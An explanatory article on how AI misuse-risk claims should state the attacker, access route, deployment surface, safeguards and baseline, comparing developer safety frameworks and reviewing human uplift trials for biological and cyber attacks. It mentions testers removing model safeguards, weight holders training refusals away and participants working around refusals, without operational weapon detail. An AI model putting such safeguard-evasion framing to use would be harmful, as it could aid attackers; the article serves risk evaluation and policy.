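# Specifying threat actor, access level and deployment surface in AI misuse-risk claims

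## What a misuse-risk claim says and what it leaves open

A misuse-risk claim is a published statement about how much an AI model helps people who want to cause harm. AI developers make these claims in model reports (also called system cards or model cards), which describe a model's tests and risks. They use the claims to justify releasing a model or putting stronger protections around it. Most of the evidence concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. The central term, uplift, means how much better an attacker does with the model than with a stated set of other tools.

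A typical example dates from February 2026. In the cybersecurity row of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the company wrote that the model "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the CCL". CCL stands for critical capability level, a term from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* for an ability that could pose a severe risk if the company added no further protections. The sentence reads like a finding, and it may well be a correct one. But it cannot be true or false until the reader knows a good deal more:

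- Who is attacking? The threat actor is the attacker a claim assumes, with a given skill, budget, group size and aim. Google DeepMind names none in the cyber row, though one row up, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it refers to "low to medium resourced threat actors".
- What is the attacker trying to do, and what counts as success? Defacing a hobbyist's website and shutting down a power grid are both cyberattacks.
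- How does the attacker reach the model? The access route is what the attacker can do to it: chat with it, call it from their own software through an API (a programming interface), fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choosing), or hold its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines.
- Through which product, and with which tools? A deployment surface is the product or interface through which people reach the model, together with the tools and safeguards active there. Google DeepMind lists six distribution channels for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including a consumer app and an API.
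- Which safeguards were on? Safeguards are measures that limit harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and user vetting.
- Compared with what? The baseline is the tools or performance against which the model-assisted attacker competes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, cite a definition that uses "status quo tools" such as internet search. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* similarly counts only uplift beyond public research and existing tools.
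- How hard did the testers try? Elicitation is the effort they spend to bring out the most a model can do. A lazy test makes any model look safe.

Some of the answers may be in other documents. Google DeepMind refers readers of the card to a longer report, on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, for details of its tests and mitigations. But a one-line verdict tends to be repeated without such details. In the August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the whole cyber finding is that the model "reaches the alert threshold for this CCL, but not the CCL". The alert threshold is an early-warning line below the CCL. In the September card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind judged the new model unlikely to reach any of its levels because 3.7 Flash had not reached them and 3.8 Flash was not materially more capable in the relevant domains. A reader who wants to know which hacker the September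 verdict refers to must go back to the August card, which does not specify one.

### Uplift as a function of its conditions

Most of the conditions fit into one line:

U(a, r, t, s) = (success of attacker *a* with access route *r*, tools *t* and safeguards *s*) − (success of the same attacker *a* on the baseline)

Success here means the share of attempts in which the attacker finishes a fixed task within a fixed time. If an attacker succeeds in 30 attempts out of 100 with the model and 20 out of 100 without it, U is 10 percentage points. U can also be negative, such as when a model gives confident but wrong answers to someone who cannot spot the errors. Comparing a novice who has the model with an expert who lacks it is useful for learning whether the model can stand in for training, but it does not measure uplift, which compares the same attacker with and without the model.

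The brackets leave out three items from the list: the task, the baseline and elicitation. The task and its success criterion are the same on both sides of the minus sign, and the baseline is the term being subtracted. A complete claim has to state both the task and the baseline, along with the four conditions in the brackets. Elicitation is left out because it describes the test, not the attack. True uplift depends on what the attacker gets out of the model, while testers can measure only what they got out of it themselves. If the attacker has more time or better software than the testers had, the measured figure will probably be too low. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of a low score often cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability, the testers elicited it badly, or nobody tried hard enough to get past the safeguards.

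An invented example shows how much depends on the brackets. Take one model, one task (say, a demanding laboratory procedure), one access route (a chat window) and no extra tools. On the baseline, which is web search and textbooks, a novice succeeds 5% of the time and an expert 60%. With the model, they do as follows:

| Attacker | Baseline | With model, safeguards on | With model, safeguards off |
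|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 6% (uplift +1 point) | 25% (uplift +20 points) |
| Expert | 60% | 68% (uplift +8 points) | 72% (uplift +12 points) |

All four uplift figures describe the same model. It gives novices next to no help with safeguards on, but makes them five times as likely to succeed with safeguards off. Experts gain eight points with safeguards on and twelve with them off. If the developer's policy counts ten points as meaningful, "no meaningful uplift" is true for both attackers with safeguards on and false for both with safeguards off. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell which condition the developer tested.

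Safeguards can even change which attacker gains more from the model. In this example, the expert gains more when safeguards are on, because the expert's questions look like ordinary work and get answers, while the novice asks outright and is refused. Removing the safeguards lets the novice gain more than the expert, who already knew most of what the model has to offer.

Developers sometimes publish more than one verdict on the same model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives two. Without mitigations, Meta could not rule out that the model met its "high risk" threshold in both the chemical and biological domain and the cybersecurity domain. With mitigations, it put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower". The two verdicts do not conflict, because they have different values of *s*.

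Meta also specified the deployment surface. Muse Spark 1.1 runs the Meta AI assistant, and outside developers can call it through an API. Meta centred its assessment on the API, where developers can connect the model to their own tools and agent software, and treated the result as an upper bound on the added risk from every other surface. This shortcut is sensible, but it works only if the safeguards on the other surfaces are at least as strong as those on the API.

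The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. Suppose a free, downloadable model already gets the novice in the table to 20%. Against that baseline, the novice's uplift with safeguards off falls from 20 points to 5, and "no meaningful uplift" becomes true even though the model itself has not changed. That conclusion is fair for this one release but a poor guide to where the technology is heading, because a series of releases that each add five points to the last can produce a large total gain for novices without any developer ever having a meaningful uplift to report.

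A real threat assessment involves many more than four combinations. Three kinds of attacker, four access routes, two sets of tools and two safeguard settings already make 48. Some hardly matter in practice. For example, "weights, safeguards on" describes few serious attackers, because someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the filters. No developer will run 48 experiments, or needs to, but developers can state which combinations they tested and which results they inferred.

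### Capability, uplift and harm

Discussions of misuse easily shift between the questions of what the model can do, what a given attacker gains from it, and how much harm follows, but answering one of these may not answer the others.

Testers can measure a model's capability without specifying an attacker, by setting it an exam or a hacking challenge. A high score shows that the model can help, but not that a particular person lacked that help before, or could get it from the model and use it. For example, in the CBRN section of the August model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind reported that expert testers found "a modest capability uplift over web baselines", and that some of them got accurate, actionable information from the model throughout both test scenarios. The company nonetheless placed the model below the critical capability level (CCL), because average scores were modest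 and certain details came out only when experts explicitly steered the model.

The second reason concerns who can get at the model's knowledge, which the model evidently has. The finding is reassuring about attackers who cannot steer the model, but much less reassuring about an attacker with a relevant doctorate, who can.

Uplift on a task is also different from harm. The US standards agency NIST explains in its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that harm to the public often requires a whole chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Attackers may need physical equipment and a way to distribute what they make, and existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the real-world risk far more than the model does. Suppose the novice in the table needs the laboratory procedure as one step in a plot, and all the other steps together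 succeed one time in fifty, with or without the model. Turning safeguards off then raises the chance that the whole plot succeeds from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is a fivefold increase but still under one in a hundred. How alarming that is depends on how many people try and what happens when one of them succeeds, neither of which is measured by a test of the model.

Developers also draw this distinction in their own planning documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes looking for scenarios in which the model could give threat actors "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm at a severe scale". Getting from uplift to expected harm requires estimates of how many attackers there are, what they want and what else stands in their way.

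### Threat modelling and the NIST draft

Computer security engineers have long described the attacker before judging the defence, a practice they call threat modelling. They write down what they are protecting, who might attack it, and what those attackers can reach and do. Without this description, "secure" has no definite meaning. Disk encryption, for example, protects a laptop's files from a thief who steals it while it is switched off, but not from someone who uses it while its owner is logged in. Cryptographers go further and include the attacker in the definition of a secure cipher, specifying what the attacker can see and how much computing it can do.

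NIST's draft guidelines take the same approach to AI models. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, released a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after NIST received comments from more than 70 experts. The guidelines are voluntary. Consultation on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, the latest step listed in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

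The draft's basic unit is the threat profile, which has four parts: the malicious task, the actor or actors who might attempt it, the ways they could use the model for it, and how harm would result. The first three carry over directly to U. The task determines what counts as success, the actor is *a*, and the ways of using the model include *r* and *t*. The mechanism of harm is outside U and concerns what happens after the attacker succeeds.

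The remaining conditions appear elsewhere in the draft, as advice on testing. NIST asks developers to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline of what attackers can already do with existing models and other digital tools. It suggests that red teams, testers who act as attackers, consider every level of access from a limited API to direct possession of the model's code and parameters, and find the lowest level at which they reach their goal. It suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. It also tells developers interpreting the results to allow for attackers who could put more effort or money into the model than the evaluators did.

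NIST acknowledges that much of this is hard to do. A developer may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and a realistic imitation of some attacks would itself be dangerous or unethical. The attacker *a* in a test is therefore usually a stand-in. A careful writer describes both the attacker the developer is worried about and the person who played that role in the test, and explains why the second is a fair proxy for the first.

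One capability can also require several threat profiles. NIST's example is software that finds security holes automatically. A criminal organisation and a nation state might use it differently, so NIST treats them as separate profiles.

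## Naming the attacker: novices, expert teams and states

A virologist asked to picture a "novice" bioweapon maker may think of a first-year doctoral student, and a police officer may think of someone who dropped science at sixteen. A model could help the first a great deal and the second hardly at all, so a claim about "novices" can be true as one of them reads it and false as the other does. Two readers will picture roughly the same attacker if the writer settles six things:

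- Training: the subject, the level, and whether the person has done this kind of work by hand or only read about it.
- Money: enough for second-hand equipment, or enough to hire people.
- Time: a weekend, six months or several years.
- Laboratory or infrastructure: a garage or a university bench, and for a hacker, servers, stolen passwords and computing power.
- Group size: one person, a handful or an organisation.
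- Goal: what the attacker wants, and from whom. A ransomware gang can try a thousand companies and rob the weakest, while a spy has to get into one particular network.

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives a good example of how to describe an attacker. Its novice group has at most an undergraduate degree in a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering or mathematics), about $15,000 to spend, and a named class of agent to make. The education limit excludes doctoral students, the budget rules out a professionally staffed laboratory, and the class of agent matters because some agents are much harder to make than others. Critics can also dispute details this specific. Someone who believes that real plotters would have $200,000 can ask for another test, which they couldn't do if the description said only "novice". The degree requirement could still be narrower, since STEM covers both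 microbiology and software engineering.

### The attackers in three developers' policies

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds depend on whom the model could help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three large developers. Two of the policies it quotes were out of date when it appeared on 20 July, because Google DeepMind had issued version 3.1 of its framework in April and Anthropic had rewritten its higher biological threshold in May. The table below uses the newer texts, along with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

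| Developer | Lower biological and chemical threshold | Higher biological and chemical threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate STEM degrees | A "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | None |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "An expert", not defined; or no attacker, if the model can do all the work itself | No attacker named |
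| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | "Low to medium resourced actors", not defined | None | No attacker named |

OpenAI's entry may become outdated. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version of the rules was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the old cyber threshold on 1 September.

Anterola and colleagues seem too generous in taking the three lower biological thresholds, which look alike, to mean roughly the same kind of person. Anthropic's phrase, "basic technical backgrounds", describes what people know, while Google DeepMind's, "low to medium resourced", describes what they have. A chemist with a doctorate and $2,000 fits Google DeepMind's phrase but is too well trained for Anthropic's, while a rich group of biology graduates fits Anthropic's and may be too rich for Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind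 also requires the uplift to occur in "reference scenarios", which its framework does not describe. Anterola and colleagues concede that the agreement is "only textual", and they would rather build a common threshold on measurements.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of a novice are closer to each other, but OpenAI specifies a *relevant* background. A civil engineering graduate matches Anthropic's example but probably falls short of OpenAI's definition.

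OpenAI's wording also becomes less precise from one document to the next. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI worries about people with "minimal expertise", who may have no technical background. Its model report, *ChatGPT agent*, gives the threshold as helping "a novice to create severe biological harm", but omits the definition of a novice and the comparison with the tools of 2021 that OpenAI makes in the framework.

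Among the higher thresholds, Anthropic's is the most precise. Until May, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic admitted, in its model report on Claude Opus 4.7, that many models already met this description if it was read literally. Under the new text, the model must be able to replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a small pool of world-leading experts. Footnotes put the pool at perhaps hundreds of people and describe the team's money and training. The required harm also changed, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse. OpenAI's threshold, by contrast, refers to an "expert" without specifying the person's field, budget or colleagues.

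Google DeepMind's framework has no higher biological threshold, but in April the company added a lower one, called a tracked capability level. It involves the same attacker but "significant" rather than "severe" harm. A researcher at the policy institute GovAI points out in the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company does not explain how the two differ in practice. The framework is therefore vague about the attacker's resources at both levels and about the difference in harm between them.

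OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds describe only what the model can do and don't specify an attacker. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses the same wording, and *Path to Astra*, a later OpenAI post on the same model, has a plainer version that also leaves out the attacker. This omission is partly reasonable, because the more of the work a model does alone, the less its user's skill matters. But someone still has to supply the goal, pay for the computing and get access to the model, and an intelligence service can meet those conditions more easily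 than a teenager can.

### Tiers for biology and cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues also offer a shorthand that works across companies, with four tiers for biological attackers (BA1 to BA4) and five for cyber attackers (AT1 to AT5).

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| BA1 | A novice with basic science training, using a known agent and published protocols |
| BA2 | A semi-skilled attacker with master's-level training, using a known agent and an improved protocol |
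| BA3 | An expert team with doctorates and laboratory access, using an enhanced or new agent |
| BA4 | A state programme, using a new agent and weaponised delivery |
| AT1 | Low-skill attacks in high volume, such as password phishing and off-the-shelf malware |
| AT2 | Business email fraud, and ransomware against small firms |
| AT3 | Ransomware, data theft and extortion against large companies |
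| AT4 | Attacks on well-defended organisations through chains of unknown flaws, or through their software suppliers |
| AT5 | Operations at the level of a nation state, against critical infrastructure or a whole country |

The biology tiers pair greater skill with greater ambition, but real attackers may not fit that pattern. No tier covers an expert team that settles for a known agent, although such a team might be more likely to succeed than one that tries to invent something. The tiers also don't specify a budget or a deadline. "BA1" therefore works well as a heading for a description like the one in STREAM, but it leaves out too much to replace that description.

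The cyber tiers differ enormously in the number of attempts and the loss per success. Anterola and colleagues illustrate their risk model by assuming 80 million phishing attempts a year, costing victims $10,000 per success, and 12 attempts at national-scale compromise, costing $10 billion per success. They chose these numbers to fit an overall estimate of cybercrime losses rather than measuring them, but the contrast is surely real. A single verdict on "cyber uplift" has to cover both kinds of attacker. The tiers also have unclear boundaries. The paper places ransomware against small firms at AT2 in its harm estimates and at AT3 in its list of scenarios. A writer who uses a tier label should therefore name the operation as well.

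A model can give a hacker the expertise to carry out new kinds of attack, or increase the scale of attacks the hacker could already carry out. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a chart from an AI security company, separates these two gains for attackers ranging from non-technical people to nation states. With more expertise, a technical non-expert can run an attack from start to finish, and a cybercrime group can attack hardened targets. With more scale, the cybercrime group can send tailored phishing messages in bulk. "Uplift for cybercriminals" could mean either gain, and a test result for one is little evidence of the other.

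### RAND's classes describe thieves of model weights

The AT tiers are easy to confuse with the OC classes, a numbered scale from the research institute RAND. RAND developed its scale to describe attackers who would break into an AI company and steal a model's weights, while the AT tiers describe people who use AI tools against somebody else, such as a hospital or a bank. Anterola and colleagues borrowed the structure of RAND's scale but changed the attackers' resources, abilities and methods, and they warn readers not to treat the AT tiers and OC classes as equivalent. Readers need this warning because both sets of labels appear in the paper. Some of its figures for AT3 come from an earlier study by Barrett and colleagues, who had labelled the same kind of ransomware attacker OC3.

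Google DeepMind's framework shows why a developer needs to consider both who would misuse a model and who could steal it. For its biological threshold, the company expects low to medium resourced actors to gain the most from the model, and it considers these actors unlikely to threaten its weights at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. So the people who would misuse the model are probably not the ones who could steal it. For cyber, the company notes that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it still recommends the same level of security, partly because defenders could respond with automation of their own.

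A developer's claim that "our security holds against OC3 attackers" is about theft and doesn't cover how much a ransomware gang gains from the public API.

### Who is left out, and why

None of the three developers has a biological threshold written for a major state programme. Anthropic came closest in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but its current policy has no such threshold. A small state programme might still count as a well-resourced team under Anthropic's policy. OpenAI describes the danger behind its lower threshold as terrorism by non-state actors, and Google DeepMind's resource limit excludes any state with a serious budget. Anterola and colleagues judge that BA4 lies beyond the higher thresholds of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

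The policies have other gaps that don't involve states. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold for any kind of hacker. Google DeepMind has no biological threshold for a rich, expert private group. It also leaves aside misuse by its own staff, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now.

There are decent reasons for leaving states out. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning the attacker could not have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. The risk that a government makes a pathogen it already knew how to make then would not qualify. Developers also have little power over what states do. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting would admit about one in a hundred of the lowest-tier hackers but nearly all state operators, who can pose as legitimate customers. A developer would also struggle to test a claim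 about states, because much of what is known about their weapons programmes is secret. OpenAI cites the handling of classified information as a reason it would consult the US government about nuclear risks.

The strongest objection is that "states" covers very different programmes. A poor country with a dozen trained microbiologists may lack a specialist whose expertise a model could supply. OpenAI's test also counts scale and cost, so by that test a state that could run ten hacking operations in 2021 and can now run a thousand has gained something new. Irregular lists "massive scaling" as the gain for state hacking groups. States can also deliver the weapons they make, which many private groups cannot, so a small gain for a state could matter more than a large one for a novice.

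Omitting established state programmes seems reasonable for known biological agents but much harder to defend for cyberattacks, where volume matters so much. Anthropic evidently thinks states can be analysed, since its policy for models that could automate research asks developers to argue that even users backed by top-tier states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that leaves state programmes out can state in one line that it did not assess them. Otherwise, some readers will assume that "no meaningful uplift" covers them.

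### Common errors

The most common mistake is to write "expert" without naming the field. Making a biological weapon involves choosing an agent, acquiring it, perhaps modifying it, stabilising it and spreading it. Few people are good at all of these, and a virologist, for example, may know nothing about aerosols. If a developer's "experts" were computational biologists, their results do not show how much a model would help someone with years of laboratory experience. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers have claimed scores "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were, and their checklist includes a description of the people in the comparison group.

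Writers also tend to assume a lone attacker where a team is more likely, which can distort the result in either direction. Take an invented plot with three stages, each needing a different specialist. A specialist succeeds at their own stage 80% of the time and an untrained person 10% of the time. The model raises the untrained figure to 30% and does nothing for specialists. Multiplying the three stages gives:

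| Attackers | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 0.8% | 7.2% | +6.4 points |
| Two different specialists | 6.4% | 19.2% | +12.8 points |
| Three different specialists | 51.2% | 51.2% | 0 points |

The pair gains twice as many points as the lone attacker, and the full team gains nothing, though it is by far the most dangerous of the three. A test on individuals would not show the pair's larger gain or the team's lack of one.

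The third error is to specify an attacker's skill but not their resources. A "PhD-level attacker" could have a university laboratory and a free year, or could be working in a home kitchen one day a week. For a hacker working through a model, money buys computing, and Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which models got further through a simulated network attack as their computing budget grew, with no plateau observed. Google DeepMind makes the opposite mistake when it specifies resources but not skill. Among the attackers in the three policies, only Anthropic's well-resourced team has both a stated budget and a stated level of training, and Anthropic does not say how long the team has.

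## Measuring uplift for a named attacker against a stated baseline

The most direct way to find out what a model adds for a named attacker is to recruit people who resemble that attacker and let half of them use the model. This is called a human uplift trial, and its design comes from drug trials. Such trials are slow and expensive, and few developers publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

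### The steps of a trial

The largest trial in a real laboratory is the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They went through these steps:

1. Recruit stand-ins for the attacker. The researchers wanted novices, so they took 153 adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.
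2. Randomise. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to a group with AI models and 76 to a control group without them. If people chose their own group, the keenest might all pick the models, and the comparison would partly measure keenness.
3. Fix the tools. Both groups had the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries on search pages.
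4. Fix the task and what counts as success. The researchers registered their main outcome before work began, so that they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. They did loosen one threshold later, but before they knew who was in which group.
5. Score blind. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.
6. Compare the groups, and give an interval as well as a single figure. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials.

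The result is an estimate of U for one attacker, one access route, one set of tools and one safeguard setting. If any of these changes, the trial has to be run again, or the writer has to argue that the result still applies.

### Early trials of planning, and what a null result means

Participants in the early trials only wrote plans, so no one had to handle anything dangerous. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three researchers play non-state attackers, such as a doomsday cult. Twelve teams spent up to seven weeks writing an attack plan. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023, with the usual safeguards on. Experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, and the average was 3.52 without a chatbot and 3.30 with one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that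 a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time if chatbots made no difference.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that helping to plan a biological attack was beyond these models. Their best evidence is that every plan scored poorly, since the comparison between groups was too small to settle much. One chatbot also refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, so the study partly measured refusals. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its tools. Two extra teams with little background in biology came last and third from last out of 15, although both had a chatbot. Another extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, came top after a less demanding review, but its biology score came mainly from carefully reading published papers.

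OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial from about the same time, in which 100 people worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. In sessions of up to five hours, they answered questions on five stages of making a biological weapon. On average, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

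The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI had given the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students used the public version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. Both the attacker and the safeguards differed between the two groups, so nobody can tell which explains the larger gain.

The finding of "not significant" also depended on the statistical method. OpenAI compared the groups on many measures and applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. It acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also points out that such methods guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a real danger may be much worse.

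Summaries soon left out these details. A post on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although the report had found a small gain that might be due to chance. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even the researchers' own conclusions might be overstated. RAND had announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although its teams had only written plans.

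A null result from a small trial can be weak evidence against uplift. Suppose a model triples novices' chance of finishing a task, from 10% to 30%. A developer tests ten novices with the model and ten without. Three succeed with the model and one without it, exactly matching the true rates. The usual test for such small numbers (Fisher's exact test, one-sided) gives p = 0.29, far above the customary limit of 0.05, so the developer reports "no significant uplift". But the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about −16 to +51 percentage points, which easily includes the true figure of +20.

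With these true success rates, a trial of this size has only about a 14% chance of reaching statistical significance, which is called its power. The other 86% of the time, the developer would miss a tripling of the success rate. Raising the power to 80% would take nearly 60 people in each group.

The same reasoning applies to RAND's study. Its published figures imply an interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points on the nine-point scale, so the chatbots could have made plans noticeably better or worse. A writer who claims that uplift is small should give the top of the interval and explain why even that much would be tolerable.

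### Larger gains on paper since 2025

Anthropic found a much bigger difference in a 2025 trial, described in its model report on Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. All participants still made critical errors.

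Anthropic's threat analysis set the acceptable limit at 2.8 times the control group's score and the level of significant additional risk at five times. Opus 4's result was 2.53 times, below both thresholds, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

The caution was wise, because the thresholds were poorly suited to the test. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, short of the five-times threshold. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the gap between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, since the gap could not exceed 0.75. The scores are also uncertain. Anthropic gives both as plus or minus 13 points, and if these are margins of error, pairing the extremes gives a ratio anywhere from 1.3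 to 6.3.

Anthropic's 2026 model report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial of more highly trained people, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The marking scheme included 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used a version of Mythos Preview without refusals made an average of 4.3 of these fatal mistakes, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Anthropic would have called an average below 1.8 notable. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, which had only six members.

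Small groups can produce odd results. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 fatal mistakes, fewer than people using its successor. The difference may be chance, or it may be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview also averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes when it did the whole task alone with agent software, so the biologists may have added little. If so, novices might have done nearly as well with it, but Anthropic did not include any.

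*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), studied novices. Ten people from non-science backgrounds and 47 with science and programming backgrounds worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI access could combine several models from mid-2025, and the control group had the internet without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures), while accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high with AI.

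On three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. On one long virology task, however, novices with models scored 53% and the control group scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave all the human participants the key scientific paper. If so, models helped novices on other tasks partly by finding the right source. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

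The paper's conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder such use seems too strong. The researchers base it on the 89.6% of participants with models who gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But the participants were answering test questions, and a model might answer many of those for any student. Participants not mentioning refusals is also much weaker evidence than a count of refusals.

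### Novices at the laboratory bench

Hong and colleagues used models from the same period, with the safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Their novices had a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks and were taught only safety and how to use AI. The main outcome was success at three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

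The trial had much less statistical power than its designers intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

The study's other measures suggest a modest benefit. With models, 68.8% of novices succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore probable, though there may be none, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely for these novices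 and these models.

Models that tripled scores on biology questions helped little at the bench, perhaps because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice may not be able to spot. Some of the work is also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better training in using the models might have helped, since four in ten of the people who had them never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But the trial gives no direct evidence of that, and heavier users did no better at growing cells.

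The two 2026 novice studies had broadly similar participants and baselines, so the difference in task is the most likely reason their results differed. Scores on written questions and measurements of laboratory uplift are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Laboratory uplift may matter little to an attacker who can pay a trained technician and needs help only with the written part.

### The narrowest claim each trial supports

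A developer who cites these trials could defend the following sentences. Each leaves a good deal out.

| Trial | Claim the data support | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (2024) | Teams of researchers with one of two safeguarded 2023 chatbots wrote attack plans no measurably better than teams with only the internet | Models that do not refuse; carrying out the plan |
| OpenAI (2024) | Biologists with a non-refusing GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of ten on short written tasks than biologists with only the internet, which may be chance | Groups; models with tools; laboratory work; new kinds of threat |
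| Anthropic, Opus 4 (2025) | A small group with Opus 4 and no safeguards scored 63% on acquisition plans, against 25% for a group with basic internet resources | The public, safeguarded model; getting materials; laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Novices with several mid-2025 models got over 17% of hard biology problems right, against about 5% with the internet and no AI | Experts using models; physical work; complete attack plans |
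| Hong and colleagues (2026) | Novices with mid-2025 models and no classifiers did not complete three laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices with the internet and no AI, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds | Trained people; later models; buying materials and setting up a laboratory |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with a non-refusing Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols for a published virus than six biologists with only the internet, but none was complete | Novices; carrying out the protocol; new agents |

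None of the six studies tested trained biologists at the bench. This gap matters because trained people can catch the errors that held the novices back and already have the manual skills that a chatbot cannot give them.

### Choosing the baseline

In all six trials, the control group had internet access but no generative AI. This baseline is easy to describe but increasingly artificial, since Hong and colleagues needed firewalls to enforce it and a real attacker in 2026 can open a chatbot. Comparing a new model with internet access alone measures what generative AI as a whole has added, and the new model may account for only a little of that.

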